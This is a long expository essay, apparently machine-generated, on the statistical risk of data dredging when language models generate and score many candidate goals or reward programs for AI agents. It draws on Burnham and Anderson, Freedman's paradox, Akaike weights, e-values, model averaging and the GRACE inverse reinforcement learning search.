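# Data dredging when candidate goals for an AI agent are generated and scored automatically

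## Scoring candidate goals and Burnham and Anderson's warning

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent is pursuing from what it does. Researchers do this with AI systems because training shapes an agent's behaviour without producing a readable statement of its goal, and a wrong guess about the goal may lead to wrong predictions about what the agent will do in a new situation. Until recently, a person wrote down a handful of possible goals and checked each against the record of the agent's behaviour. Now a language model can write hundreds, and a short program can score and rank them.

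The goal at the top of such a list fits the record better than the others do, but it may not be the agent's goal. Statisticians met the same problem long before anyone asked about it in AI. Burnham and Anderson (2002), in *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference*, warned biologists against *data dredging*, which is searching data with few or no prior questions and then reporting whatever turns up as if somebody had predicted it. They were writing about regressions on wildlife data, not goals, but the scoring works the same way in both cases, so most of their warning applies to goals too.

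A *candidate goal* is a hypothesis about the agent's goal that is precise enough to predict the agent's choices. The *candidate set* is all the candidate goals that are compared, including any that are later discarded. The *proposer* is the language model or search procedure that writes them.

### From a goal to a likelihood

Suppose a software agent runs a simulated warehouse and chooses twenty times which of two waiting parcels to send out. A researcher has three hypotheses about its goal: to deliver as much value as possible, to travel as little as possible, or to miss no deadline. In each choice, each goal favours one of the two parcels.

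No agent follows a goal perfectly, so each candidate needs an error rate. Suppose the agent sends the parcel that the goal favours with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1. The *likelihood* of the candidate is the probability that it gives to the behaviour actually observed, which is the product of these numbers over all the choices. If the value goal gets 18 choices right and 2 wrong, its likelihood is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. That looks hopeless, but any particular sequence of twenty choices is improbable, and only the comparison matters. A coin toss gives the same sequence a probability of about one in a million, nearly 1,600 times less. (The 0.1 comes from the data as well: with 2 misses in 20, it is the error rate that makes the likelihood highest.)

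Economists have already scored an AI agent this way. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 and fitted a set of candidate strategies to both sides. Each strategy predicts a move in every round, and the player does the opposite at some "tremble" rate. The likelihood is again the product of the probabilities of the moves across rounds. GPT-5.2 trembled in 2 to 3 per cent of rounds. Its most common strategy in every condition was tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. These results describe the rules GPT-5.2 plays by, not the goals that would explain why it follows them, but the same scoring method works for goals without any change.

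Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation prescribe the same moves until somebody defects. In the games where people could chat with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, and the rest could not be used to tell the two strategies apart. A long record of an agent's behaviour may likewise contain very few choices where two candidate goals would lead to different actions.

For goals proper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict it. The paper represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and replaces the error rate with a "rationality" parameter that sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Its example is a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. With the parameter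 at its best value, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts each move with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference of 0.19 is the measure of how goal-directed the mouse is. The paper also extends the measure to a class of utility functions by using whichever function in the class best predicts the behaviour. Enlarging the class can then raise the score but never lower it, which is harmless when measuring how well *some* goal fits but can mislead anyone trying to identify which goal the agent has.

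### AIC and Akaike weights

Likelihood alone favours whichever candidate has the most room to adapt to the data. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, corrects for part of this:

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

Here L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and K is the number of parameters that somebody had to estimate. Lower is better. The first term measures misfit. The second is there because parameters tuned to one data set fit that data set better than they would fit a fresh one. As Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain, Akaike found that log L is too flattering by about K, at least in large samples and for reasonably good models, and the factor of 2 is a historical habit. They recommend an extra correction for small samples. With twenty choices and one parameter it adds only about 0.2, so the warehouse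 scores leave it out:

| Candidate | Choices predicted | Error rate | log L | AIC | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the most value | 18 of 20 | 0.10 | −6.50 | 15.0 | 0.87 |
| Travel the least | 17 of 20 | 0.15 | −8.45 | 18.9 | 0.12 |
| Miss no deadline | 14 of 20 | 0.30 | −12.22 | 26.4 | 0.003 |
| Coin toss | none | fixed at 0.5 | −13.86 | 27.7 | 0.002 |

The last column turns the scores into shares of support. To get it, subtract the lowest AIC in the set from each candidate's AIC, call the difference Δ, and compute

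wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σᵣ exp(−Δᵣ/2)

where the sum runs over the whole set. The top of the fraction is the candidate's likelihood relative to the winner's, after the penalty for parameters. The bottom rescales these numbers so that they add up to one. The travel goal has a Δ of 3.9, which gives exp(−1.95) = 0.14, and dividing by the total of 1.15 gives 0.12. By Burnham and Anderson's rules of thumb a Δ of 2 or less means substantial support, 4 to 7 considerably less, and more than 10 essentially none.

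Burnham and Anderson define a model's weight as the evidence that it is the best approximation in the set, *given* that one model in the set must be the best. The 0.87 is therefore not the probability that the agent wants to deliver value. The weights would add up to one even if every candidate were poor, so Burnham and Anderson advise checking at the outset that the most general model fits acceptably. In the warehouse, the coin toss provides a small part of that check, since a goal that scores no better than it explains nothing.

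Each candidate's weight also depends on which other candidates are in the set. Adding a candidate changes all the weights, but the ratio between any two existing ones stays the same (about 7 to 1 for value over travel).

Suppose a proposer sees the table and the two choices that the value goal predicted wrongly. In one, the valuable parcel was in the cold store, so the proposer suggests a new goal, "deliver the most value, but stay out of the cold store", which predicts 19 choices and has an AIC of 9.9. The other wrong prediction involved a fragile parcel. Adding a second exception to cover it reduces the error rate to zero and the AIC to 2. With every version still in the set, the goal with two exceptions has a weight of 98 per cent, and the original goal's weight has fallen from 87 per cent to about 0.15 per cent.

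The formula added no penalty for the exceptions, even though the proposer chose them by looking at the data, because K counts only estimated numbers. Adding 2 for each exception would raise the score only to 6, still far below 15. That penalty is too small, because choosing one clause from dozens of possible wordings leaves much more freedom than estimating one rate. The exceptions may also describe random errors that need no explanation, since an agent that errs one time in ten makes two errors in twenty on average.

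### Two kinds of dredging

The proposer just did the first of the two kinds of dredging that Burnham and Anderson describe. An analyst fits a model, looks at the result, adds a promising variable, tries a transformation, and continues until nearly everything left in the model is "significant". Each step depends on the result of the previous one. They expect the final model to be overfitted and unstable. Another sample from the same process would probably have led to a different model, and predictions on new data will often be much worse than the final statistics suggest. They add that there is traditionally no valid way to attach a margin of error to the outcome, because nobody can know what the analyst would have tried if the data had been different. They compare the analyst to a spectator at a car race who keeps moving the bet to whichever car is in the lead, which improves the final prediction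 but changes the rules of the bet.

In the other kind of data dredging, the analyst has little prior idea of what matters and fits "all possible models" in a single pass. With 20 variables, each included or left out, there are more than a million models, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Burnham and Anderson call this implicitly data-dependent and say it leads to the same problems even though no intermediate result steers the search, since with so many models some are bound to fit well by chance. In the extreme case, known as Freedman's paradox, a search through irrelevant variables produces a convincing regression. A goal with 20 optional exception clauses likewise has more than a million versions.

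One possible remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so testing 1,000 models lowers the usual 0.05 to 0.00005. In the warehouse agent's case, coin tosses would match a given goal on 18 or more of 20 choices about once in 5,000 tries. That probability, 0.0002, is well below the usual threshold for a goal named in advance, but it is too high to meet the corrected threshold for the best of 1,000 goals. Burnham and Anderson call the remedy "hardly satisfactory" and complain that analysts have responded by ignoring the issue and pretending that the usual methods still apply.

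Burnham and Anderson accept dredging in the early stages of a project, or after a planned analysis, so long as the researcher admits how the result came about and treats it with more caution. They describe a continuum from venial to mortal sins, with a fine line somewhere along it. The order matters because, as they put it, "one can never go from post hoc to a priori". In *Null Hypothesis Testing*, Anderson, Burnham and Thompson likewise say that researchers, whatever statistical method they prefer, should keep conclusions that rest on prior considerations clearly separate from those that came out of dredging. For the warehouse agent, that means reporting the cold-store exception as an idea suggested by the twenty choices that still has to be tested on others.

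### Language models as proposers

Both kinds of data dredging can occur when a language model writes the goals. If the model is given the scores and revises the most promising goals, it is doing the iterative kind, and it can do so faster and for longer than a person. The single-pass kind occurs when the model lists three hundred goals at once and a program ranks them.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an iterative system in which a language model plays games against bots and writes hypotheses about each opponent's strategy or goal. When the model writes a new hypothesis, it is given its five best-scoring earlier ones to refine. A hypothesis gains value when it correctly predicts the opponent's next move and loses value when it fails, so it isn't scored on the behaviour that inspired it. This guards against dredging, but only partly, because a hypothesis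 can still succeed by luck. With the paper's settings, a hypothesis that starts from zero needs four correct predictions in a row before the system relies on it. If the opponent has two equally likely moves, blind guessing achieves this one time in sixteen, and the system keeps several hypotheses running at once, which makes it more likely that at least one will succeed by luck.

The single pass can be small. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about which restaurants a simulated walker prefers, then scored each by the likelihood of the walker's moves. In one scenario, the walker heads for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and turns back to a Chinese one. The hypothesis that fits this best (Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican) received 48.4 per cent of the probability.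 When the Japanese restaurant was open and the walker turned back anyway, the same hypothesis received 0.3 per cent. The list was short, and in their method the language model writes it before it receives any moves, so Burnham and Anderson would have little reason to object, at least to the timing.

A much longer list need not be reckless either. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked people to guess which word somebody was spelling with lettered blocks. They compared these guesses with those of a program that scored every English word the blocks could spell, between 145 and 807 words. Earlier versions of the task had used a fixed set of 5 to 20 words. Hundreds of candidates did no obvious harm, but the conditions were favorable. A dictionary had fixed the list in advance, the words had sensible prior probabilities, and the right answer was certain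 to be on the list. No comparable list exists for the goals an AI agent might have.

Without a dictionary, the candidate set tends to grow as the data come in. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping and household assistant in which a language model maintains a list of hypothesised goals. These are a human user's goals, inferred from conversation, not an AI agent's. The list starts with only the "Unspecified Goal". After each remark by the user, the system estimates how probable that remark would be from a person with each goal on the list, and from a person with no stated goal. If the remark is most probable from the person with no stated goal, nothing on the list explains it, and the language model proposes additions. The language model also removes goals that look irrelevant, and the system drops any that have ranked last for too many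 rounds.

The Unspecified Goal is a good idea because, like the coin toss in the warehouse, it provides a way to detect when all the candidates are poor. But after adding new goals, the system scores the enlarged set on the same remark and transcript that prompted the new ones, and a goal written to explain a remark will usually explain it. This does little damage in grocery shopping, since a user who dislikes the basket can say so in the next round. Someone who infers an agent's goal from a fixed log gets no such correction unless they arrange for one.

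### How many candidates

Burnham and Anderson recommend a set of roughly 4 to 20 models, each representing a hypothesis that the researcher can defend before examining the data. They allow that some practical problems might call for 70 to 100 or more, and that larger data sets usually come with larger sets of models. Two years later they wrote more bluntly that analysing hundreds or thousands of models is not justified, except when prediction is the only aim or in the most exploratory work. They had seen people fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200 and did not consider this reasonable.

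These numbers come from the advice of experienced analysts, not from a theorem, and Burnham and Anderson say in their 2002 book that the field needs better-supported guidelines on the question. A strict cutoff that accepted 20 goals and rejected 25 would be odd. Having a reason for each goal before looking at the data seems to matter more than the exact count. The set may also change over time. In the 2004 account, new hypotheses are added and unsupported ones are dropped, but fresh data arrive between rounds. The warehouse proposer went from one round to the next without fresh data.

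Anwar and Georgalos fitted six strategies, although an earlier study had listed 24, partly because a large set "risks overfitting" when the games are short. Burnham and Anderson ask for this kind of restraint. But Anwar and Georgalos also tried other combinations of strategies and reported the one with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, a relative of AIC. The data therefore influenced which strategies were included, even though the set was small and well motivated. Anwar and Georgalos disclose this, as Burnham and Anderson also advise.

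Burnham and Anderson also accept that the set of models can be too small, because no amount of analysis will find a good model that is not in it. In the car race, a car that fails to qualify cannot win, even if it was the fastest. They therefore want the set to be small but still large enough not to leave out a very good model. They advise including every model with a reasonable prior justification, and they suspect that a little overfitting does less harm than underfitting.

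I expect this pull to be stronger for goals than for regressions, if only because a biologist can list the measured variables. Ma and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a designer to anticipate every goal a person might have, and an AI agent may have goals that would not occur to a person.

Suppose the warehouse agent is really trying to keep one loading bay empty, which usually means sending out the most valuable parcel. The value goal still gets its 87 per cent, and a reader can't tell from the table that a better candidate is missing. A proposer that writes hundreds of goals makes such an omission less likely, whether or not machine-written goals can count as prior ones, but with so many candidates, a wrong goal is more likely to score well by chance.

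## What a search finds when every candidate is wrong

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman demonstrated what is now called Freedman's paradox. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, called the last column the outcome, and used a regression to explain it by the other 50. Then, as many analysts do with real data, he dropped the variables that looked useless and fitted a second regression to the rest, using the same 100 rows. The second regression seemed to show a definite relationship, but it was, in Freedman's words, "between noise and noise".

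Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, repeated the experiment. His first regression had an overall p-value of 0.09, which was correctly not significant by the usual standard. He then kept only the 21 of the 50 variables that passed a loose screen (an individual p-value below 0.25). In the second regression, the overall p-value was 0.00001, and 14 of the 21 were significant at the 5 per cent level, where noise alone should produce about one. Standard diagnostic checks, such as those for outliers, found no problems.

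Raftery did one run and Freedman did ten, while Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, did a thousand. The average p-value fell from 0.50 in the first regression to 0.011 in the second, even though the share of variation explained also fell, from 50 to 31 per cent. The second regression looks far more convincing despite fitting worse because its p-value is calculated as if the variables still in it, about a dozen on average, were the only ones ever tried.

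The same mistake is easy to make when ranking goals, even though ranking involves no regression. For example, a language model writes fifty goals, and someone discards those that fit the record badly, then reports how well the remaining few fit that same record.

Using the same data to choose the winner and to measure how good it is causes an error called *model selection bias*. Burnham and Anderson explain that a strong variable is selected for the final model in almost any sample, and its estimated effect is sound. A variable that barely matters is selected in perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of samples, mostly those in which chance has exaggerated its effect, so its estimated effect in a final model is usually too large. They cite a statistician who searched 150 candidates in weather data and found effects that looked overwhelmingly significant but could have the wrong sign.

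### A million regressions on each data set

Averaging across all the candidates might work better than picking one winner, if the picking causes the trouble. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, tested this on 1,000 data sets of random numbers, each with 40 rows, an outcome and 20 predictors. They fitted all 1,048,576 regressions that 20 predictors allow to each data set. They then averaged the coefficients, weighting each regression by its Akaike weight (its share of support among the regressions) and counting a coefficient as zero when a regression left that predictor out. For comparison they used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time and ends with a single regression.

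Every true coefficient was zero, so a 95 per cent confidence interval should have contained zero 95 times in 100. The intervals from averaging contained it between 94 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor, while those from stepwise selection contained it 41.9 per cent of the time on average. Stepwise selection keeps a predictor only when its estimate is some distance from zero, so the surviving estimates cluster on both sides of zero, with a gap around it. Lukacs and colleagues had used a lenient threshold, a p-value of 0.15. They point out that coverage would have been 0 per cent at the stricter threshold of 0.05, because a predictor would survive only if its interval excluded zero.

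This comparison somewhat favours averaging, which pulls estimates towards zero, because zero is the correct answer here. In a second simulation, Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a small real effect of 0.05 and added seven useless ones. Stepwise selection put the effect at 0.168 on average, more than three times too high, and averaging put it at 0.031, which is too low but much closer. Stepwise selection's estimate was too high because it chose the predictor only when the sample greatly overstated the effect, not because it chose the predictor too often.

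Lukacs and colleagues say that ranking the regressions by AIC, even in its small-sample version, and keeping the best one would give results similar to those of stepwise selection. The improvement comes from averaging across the regressions. This is a problem for goal searches, which usually produce a ranked list with a winner at the top.

Even after this success, they write that they "do not advocate using all possible models" for scientific questions. The predictors in their simulation were also unrelated to each other, so a coefficient meant the same thing in every regression and it made sense to average it. This may not carry over to goals, because two goals may have no quantity in common except the behaviour they predict.

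### Three hundred useless goals

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is exact. An agent makes 40 random choices between two options, so no goal explains anything. A proposer has written 300 candidate goals without seeing the record of those choices. For every choice, each goal favours one option and gives it a probability of 0.75. The goals' predictions are unrelated to each other.

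An average candidate matches 20 of the 40 choices. A particular candidate matches 29 or more with a probability of 0.0032, or about once in 311 tries. With 300 candidates, the probability that at least one gets that far is

1 − (1 − 0.0032)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

Suppose the winner has 29 matches. Its likelihood is 0.75²⁹ × 0.25¹¹, and the likelihood of a coin toss is 0.5⁴⁰, so the winner beats the coin toss by 1.5²⁹ × 0.5¹¹, or about 62 to 1. Each extra match triples a candidate's likelihood, so the winner beats a rival with 20 matches by 3⁹, or 19,683, to 1. On 40 fresh choices, however, the winner can expect 20 matches, like every other candidate, and if it gets exactly 20, the coin toss beats it by 315 to 1. A reader who saw only the first two ratios would probably accept the winner.

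AIC does not help, because its penalty depends on the number of fitted parameters and these candidates have none. The penalty also ignores how many candidates were compared, so it would be the same for one candidate as for 300. If the researcher estimated the winner's error rate from the data, as in the warehouse, AIC would add 2 to the winner's score, and the winner would still beat the coin toss by about 25 to 1.

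Cross-validation, the usual alternative, does no better here. It holds out one choice at a time, fits the model to the rest and scores the model's prediction of the held-out choice. A goal with no fitted parameters predicts each choice the same way whether or not that choice is held out, so its cross-validated score equals its log-likelihood.

Even where cross-validation does have parameters to fit, the best of many cross-validated scores is too high. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, worked out roughly how much too high. Suppose that K candidates are all exactly as good as some baseline, and that chance scatters their scores around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of them can then be expected to beat the baseline by about

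Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K) × σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For two candidates this is 0.7 standard deviations, and for 300 it is 2.9. In the illustration one standard deviation is 3.16 matches, so the formula puts the best score at 29.3, against an exact average of just under 29. McLatchie and Vehtari treat a leader that falls below this line as practically equivalent to the baseline. They also warn that the bias tends to compound when a search goes in steps and each step starts from the last winner, which is how the warehouse proposer added its exceptions.

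A strong candidate removes most of the danger. In their simulations with 100 data points and 100 candidate regressions, the bias faded once the one real effect reached about 0.3 (on a scale where the outcome has a standard deviation of about 1). Likewise, if the agent really followed one of the 300 goals nine times in ten, that goal would match about 36 choices, and the useless goals would produce a score that high in only about 3 searches out of 100,000. The danger remains when the record is short or the agent follows its goal only loosely.

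Burnham and Anderson mostly dismissed the worry that picking the candidate with the lowest AIC biases that AIC. They argue that all the candidates are scored on the same data, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and since only the differences between scores matter, most of the bias cancels. They add the condition that the set of candidates should not be large. Their argument is reasonable for a dozen regressions that share most of their variables, but it fails for 300 unrelated goals, whose scores do not move together. In that case, the winner's lead over the coin toss is a difference between scores, and it is entirely bias.

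### Paying for the number of candidates

One way to correct for the number of candidates is to spread prior probability over them. If the coin toss gets half of the prior probability and the 300 goals share the other half equally, each goal starts 300 times less probable than the coin toss. A likelihood ratio of 62 then brings the winning goal's odds against the coin toss to 62/300, or about 0.2, so the coin toss is still favored by almost 5 to 1.

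The same calculation works for searches of other sizes. "Typical" in this table means the median:

| Candidates tried | Typical best score out of 40 | Likelihood ratio against the coin toss | Ratio divided by candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 28 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 29 | 62 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 187 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1,685 | 0.17 |

The third column keeps growing as the search gets bigger, until some candidate matches all 40 choices, while the last stays well below 1. This is because a useless candidate's likelihood ratio averages exactly 1. In each random choice, the predicted option comes up half the time and multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Otherwise, the other option comes up and multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. These two factors average 1, and because the choices are independent, the average of the product over all 40 is also 1.

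Hardly any candidate has a ratio near 1, though. One with 20 matches has a ratio of 0.003, and a few lucky candidates with very large ratios raise the average. The average of the 300 ratios also has an expected value of 1, and it measures the evidence that the agent follows *one of* these goals, whichever it is, compared with the coin toss. When a single winner has 29 matches, its ratio is 62 and the other 299 ratios are expected to total about 86, so the average is about 0.5 and the evidence favors the coin toss over the list as a whole by about 2 to 1.

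A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. So a researcher who announces a discovery only when the average ratio is at least 20 will raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, however many candidates there are. The candidates need not even be independent, since overlap does not change the expected value of an average. (Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value.)

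A goal that the agent really follows can still have strong support after the correction for the number of candidates. With 36 matches, its likelihood ratio is about 136,000, and dividing by 300 leaves 455. On the AIC scale, dividing by 300 is equivalent to a penalty of 11.4 points, and a tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only 4.6 more. Dividing by 300 gives every candidate an equal share. A researcher might instead give larger shares to goals that the agent's training makes plausible, although statisticians disagree about how far anyone can justify such choices.

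All of this assumes that the proposer wrote the list without seeing the record. A goal written after seeing the record can match all 40 choices if it includes enough exceptions, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 11 million. Dividing that by 300 makes no real difference, and nobody knows the right divisor, because it would have to account for the goals the proposer might have written for other records.

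### The coin toss as a baseline

The coin toss needs a substantial share of the prior probability as well as a place on the list. Suppose there is one winner, with 29 matches. If all 301 candidates, including the coin toss, start with equal shares, the coin toss ends up with less than 1 per cent of the support and the winner with about 42 per cent. If the coin toss starts with half the prior probability, it ends up with about 67 per cent and the winner with about 14 per cent.

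A similar approach works in regression. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, considered the extreme case of many candidate predictors that are all unrelated to the outcome. Standard selection methods often choose some of them and report a highly significant result. Their Bayesian method usually keeps only the null model, which has no predictors, or a small set of models that includes it. The null model serves the same purpose as the coin toss, and the method can keep it only because it is among the candidates.

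Burnham and Anderson describe another baseline that doesn't require choosing a prior. They had data on body fat and 13 body measurements and wanted to know how much each measurement mattered. For each one, they added up the Akaike weights of all the regressions that included it. To find what total a useless measurement would get, they shuffled the values of one measurement among the people, which destroyed any relation to body fat, and fitted all the regressions again. They did this 100 times for each measurement, and the typical total was about 0.3, which might otherwise look like modest support. The real totals for the chest and the knee were 0.28 and 0.29, so on this evidence they contributed nothing, while the total for the abdomen was 1.00.

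For goals, one could shuffle the agent's choices among the situations and repeat the whole search, perhaps a hundred times. If the winners on shuffled records often do as well as the winner on the real record, the real winner's score means little. If the language model writes goals after reading the real record, it should also read each shuffled record and write new goals for it. The comparison then accounts for the goals the model might have written, even though no one can count them. A hundred repeats would take a hundred extra runs of the language model.

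Passing either test rules out only random behavior with respect to the candidates, and most agents worth studying don't behave that way. The warehouse agent is really trying to keep a loading bay empty, but the wrong goal, "deliver the most value", would still easily beat both the coin toss and the shuffled records.

### Averaging over goals

Lukacs and colleagues averaged coefficients. A goal has no coefficient that means the same thing in every other candidate, but every candidate does predict what the agent will do next, and one can average those predictions:

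P(next choice) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(next choice)

where Pᵢ is the probability that candidate i gives to the choice and wᵢ is the candidate's weight. In the warehouse, the weights were 0.87 for the value goal and 0.12 for the travel goal. Suppose that the next choice is between a valuable parcel far away and a cheap one nearby. The value goal gives the valuable parcel a probability of 0.90 and the travel goal gives it 0.15, so the average is about 0.80.

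An averaged goal would lead to a different prediction. An agent that cared mostly about value and a little about distance would take the nearby parcel whenever the difference in value was small enough. That is a separate hypothesis, which nobody has scored. Burnham and Anderson make a similar distinction for regressions. They recommend averaging when the aim is to predict or to estimate something that all the models share. When the models have different interpretations and the aim is to understand, they recommend reporting the best model along with its serious competitors. Averaging can therefore improve a forecast of the agent's behaviour without identifying the agent's goal.

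How much averaging improves the forecast depends on the weights. In the 300-candidate illustration, the true probability of either option is 0.5, but the forecast from the top-scoring goal alone is 0.75 for the more likely option. If the other goals split evenly on the next choice, averaging with equal prior weights lowers this to 0.60, and giving the coin toss half the prior weight lowers it to 0.53.

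Averaging also offers limited protection when the right goal is missing from the list. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, point out that in this case the standard Bayesian average puts all its weight on the single candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth as data accumulate. With a long enough record of the loading-bay agent, one wrong goal would therefore get nearly 100 per cent of the weight. Their alternative, *stacking*, chooses the weights so that the combined prediction does best on left-out observations, and it can keep weight on several candidates indefinitely. But with 300 fixed goals and 40 choices, stacking has to tune 300 weights on the same 40 choices the search has already used, so I would expect it to overfit.

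### Paraphrases

A language model asked for hundreds of goals will probably write some of them more than once. "Travel as little as possible", "keep the routes short" and "minimise distance" may be one goal in three wordings. If each wording counts as a separate candidate, each gets its own share of the support, and the goal's combined weight grows with the number of times the model restated it.

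Suppose the warehouse list contained ten wordings of the travel goal and one of the value goal. The value goal would still outweigh each wording by 7 to 1, but the ten wordings together would have 59 per cent of the weight, up from 12, and the value goal would fall from 87 per cent to 41. In the choice between the valuable parcel and the nearby one, the averaged probability of the valuable parcel would drop from 0.80 to 0.46. The forecast would switch to the nearby parcel, although the agent had done nothing new.

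Burnham and Anderson call this model redundancy. In one of their examples, from estimating the size of animal populations, four variants of one model reduce the weight of a single model of another type to 0.40, when it should have been 0.73. To correct this, they divide the prior among kinds of model first, then among the variants of each kind. In the warehouse example, the travel goal would get one share, and each of its ten wordings would get a tenth of that share. Stacking, which Yao and colleagues define as a search for the best weighted combination of predictions, also avoids the problem, because adding an exact copy of a candidate creates no new combinations.

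Burnham and Anderson doubted that redundancy would be a problem in a carefully built set of models, and they preferred to remove duplicates at the start. That takes an afternoon with 20 hand-written models, but with hundreds of machine-written goals it is harder to decide which ones count as the same. The agent's recorded behavior is a poor guide because different goals can fit it equally well, as tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation do until somebody defects. It would be safer to compare what two goals predict across many situations, including ones the agent has not yet faced, and to merge them only if they agree nearly everywhere.

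Paraphrases also reduce the effective size of the search. If the 300 useless candidates were 30 goals in ten wordings each, the probability that the best of them matches at least 29 choices would be 9 per cent instead of 62. Dividing a single wording's ratio by 300 would then be too large a correction. Adding the support for all ten wordings fixes this, because ten shares of 1/300 make 1/30.

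## Searching for reward programs that explain an agent's demonstrations

A candidate goal can be a short computer program instead of a sentence. Researchers have built a system in which a language model writes thousands of these programs to do *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

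Most people in the field want the reward so that they can train a robot or program to do what the expert did. The method also suits goal inference, and *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used it to recover the implicit reward functions of language models trained on human feedback. In both uses, many reward functions lead to the same demonstrations, which is why *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the problem "inherently underconstrained". The robotics method *Masked IRL* addresses this ambiguity by adding written instructions, because demonstrations show how to do a task but not what matters in it.

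### How GRACE works

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, describe a search for reward functions that they developed at Apple and first released in October 2025. It goes like this:

1. A language model reads some of the expert's trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of states in one attempt at a task) and writes a first batch of reward functions in Python. Each function takes a state and returns a number. The aim is high numbers for the expert's states and low numbers for *negative* states, which usually come from random play.
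2. A program computes each function's fitness, which measures how well it separates the two groups.
3. The search draws functions to revise, favouring those with high fitness. For each one, the language model receives the code, a sample of the states that the code scored badly, the numbers it gave them, and an instruction to fix the errors.
4. The search pools the revised functions with the old ones, keeps the best 20, and goes back to step 3, for up to 100 generations.
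5. At the end, it returns the single function with the highest fitness.

The fitness of a reward function r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the probability that a comparison policy takes the recorded action. D(s) turns the reward into a probability that the state came from the expert. If π is 0.25, a reward of 2 gives 0.97 and a reward of −3 gives 0.17. Fitness is therefore a kind of log-likelihood, but of the labels "expert" and "negative", not of the expert's choices. "Deliver the most value" had to predict which of two parcels the warehouse agent would send. A GRACE reward only has to tell the expert's states from whatever somebody put in the negative set.

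This is the iterative kind of dredging. Burnham and Anderson warn about studying the residuals, the gaps between a model's predictions and the data, and adding a variable when they show a pattern. The badly scored states are GRACE's residuals, and the language model's only task is to revise the reward program to correct them. Burnham and Anderson advise caution after a single step like this. GRACE can take 2,000 steps, with 20 revisions in each of 100 generations, and Sapora and colleagues report an average of about 2,000 language-model calls for each task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots.

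The fitness score also has no penalty for complexity. Sapora and colleagues argue that writing rewards as code itself restrains the search, presumably because a program that lists special cases is awkward to write and rarely works elsewhere. In some experiments, they also let the language model clean the data. It can label some of the expert's states as irrelevant to the task, and these then count as negative. The model that proposes the reward programs can therefore influence which observations those programs have to explain, which would worry Burnham and Anderson at least as much as the revisions.

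### Perfect accuracy from eight demonstrations

The main test used BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues chose 20 levels, including three they designed themselves so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. For each level they collected about 500 expert trajectories from a planning program that solves the levels optimally, and about 500 negative trajectories from random play. The search used at most 16 of these trajectories.

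With eight expert trajectories, accuracy on held-out trajectories reached 1.0 on every level, meaning that the reward function scored every expert state above every negative one. (The paper also calls this accuracy "fitness", although the formula above can never exceed zero.) A single negative trajectory was enough to reach an accuracy of 0.95, given enough expert trajectories.

This heavily dredged result did not do much worse on new data, although Burnham and Anderson would have expected it to. One reason is that the expert is an optimal planner and makes no mistakes, whereas the warehouse proposer went wrong by writing exceptions to explain random errors. Another is that the episode ends at success, so only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as an expert state, and a solved level looks very different from the states reached by random wandering.

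Luck is not a good explanation either. If each held-out trajectory counts as one observation, which the reward classifies rightly or wrongly, a true error rate above about 0.3 per cent would produce at least one error in some 980 trajectories more than 95 per cent of the time. GRACE also reached 1.0 on Android phones, but the evidence there is much weaker. The experts were people using the Clock app, and the search held out 20 per cent of their 28 demonstrations, or five or six.

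### Wrong rewards that would also pass

The BabyAI score shows that GRACE's functions can distinguish a solved level from random play, but not that they capture what the expert was trying to do. Random play rarely comes close to completing a task, so a function that leaves out half of the instruction can still classify every state correctly.

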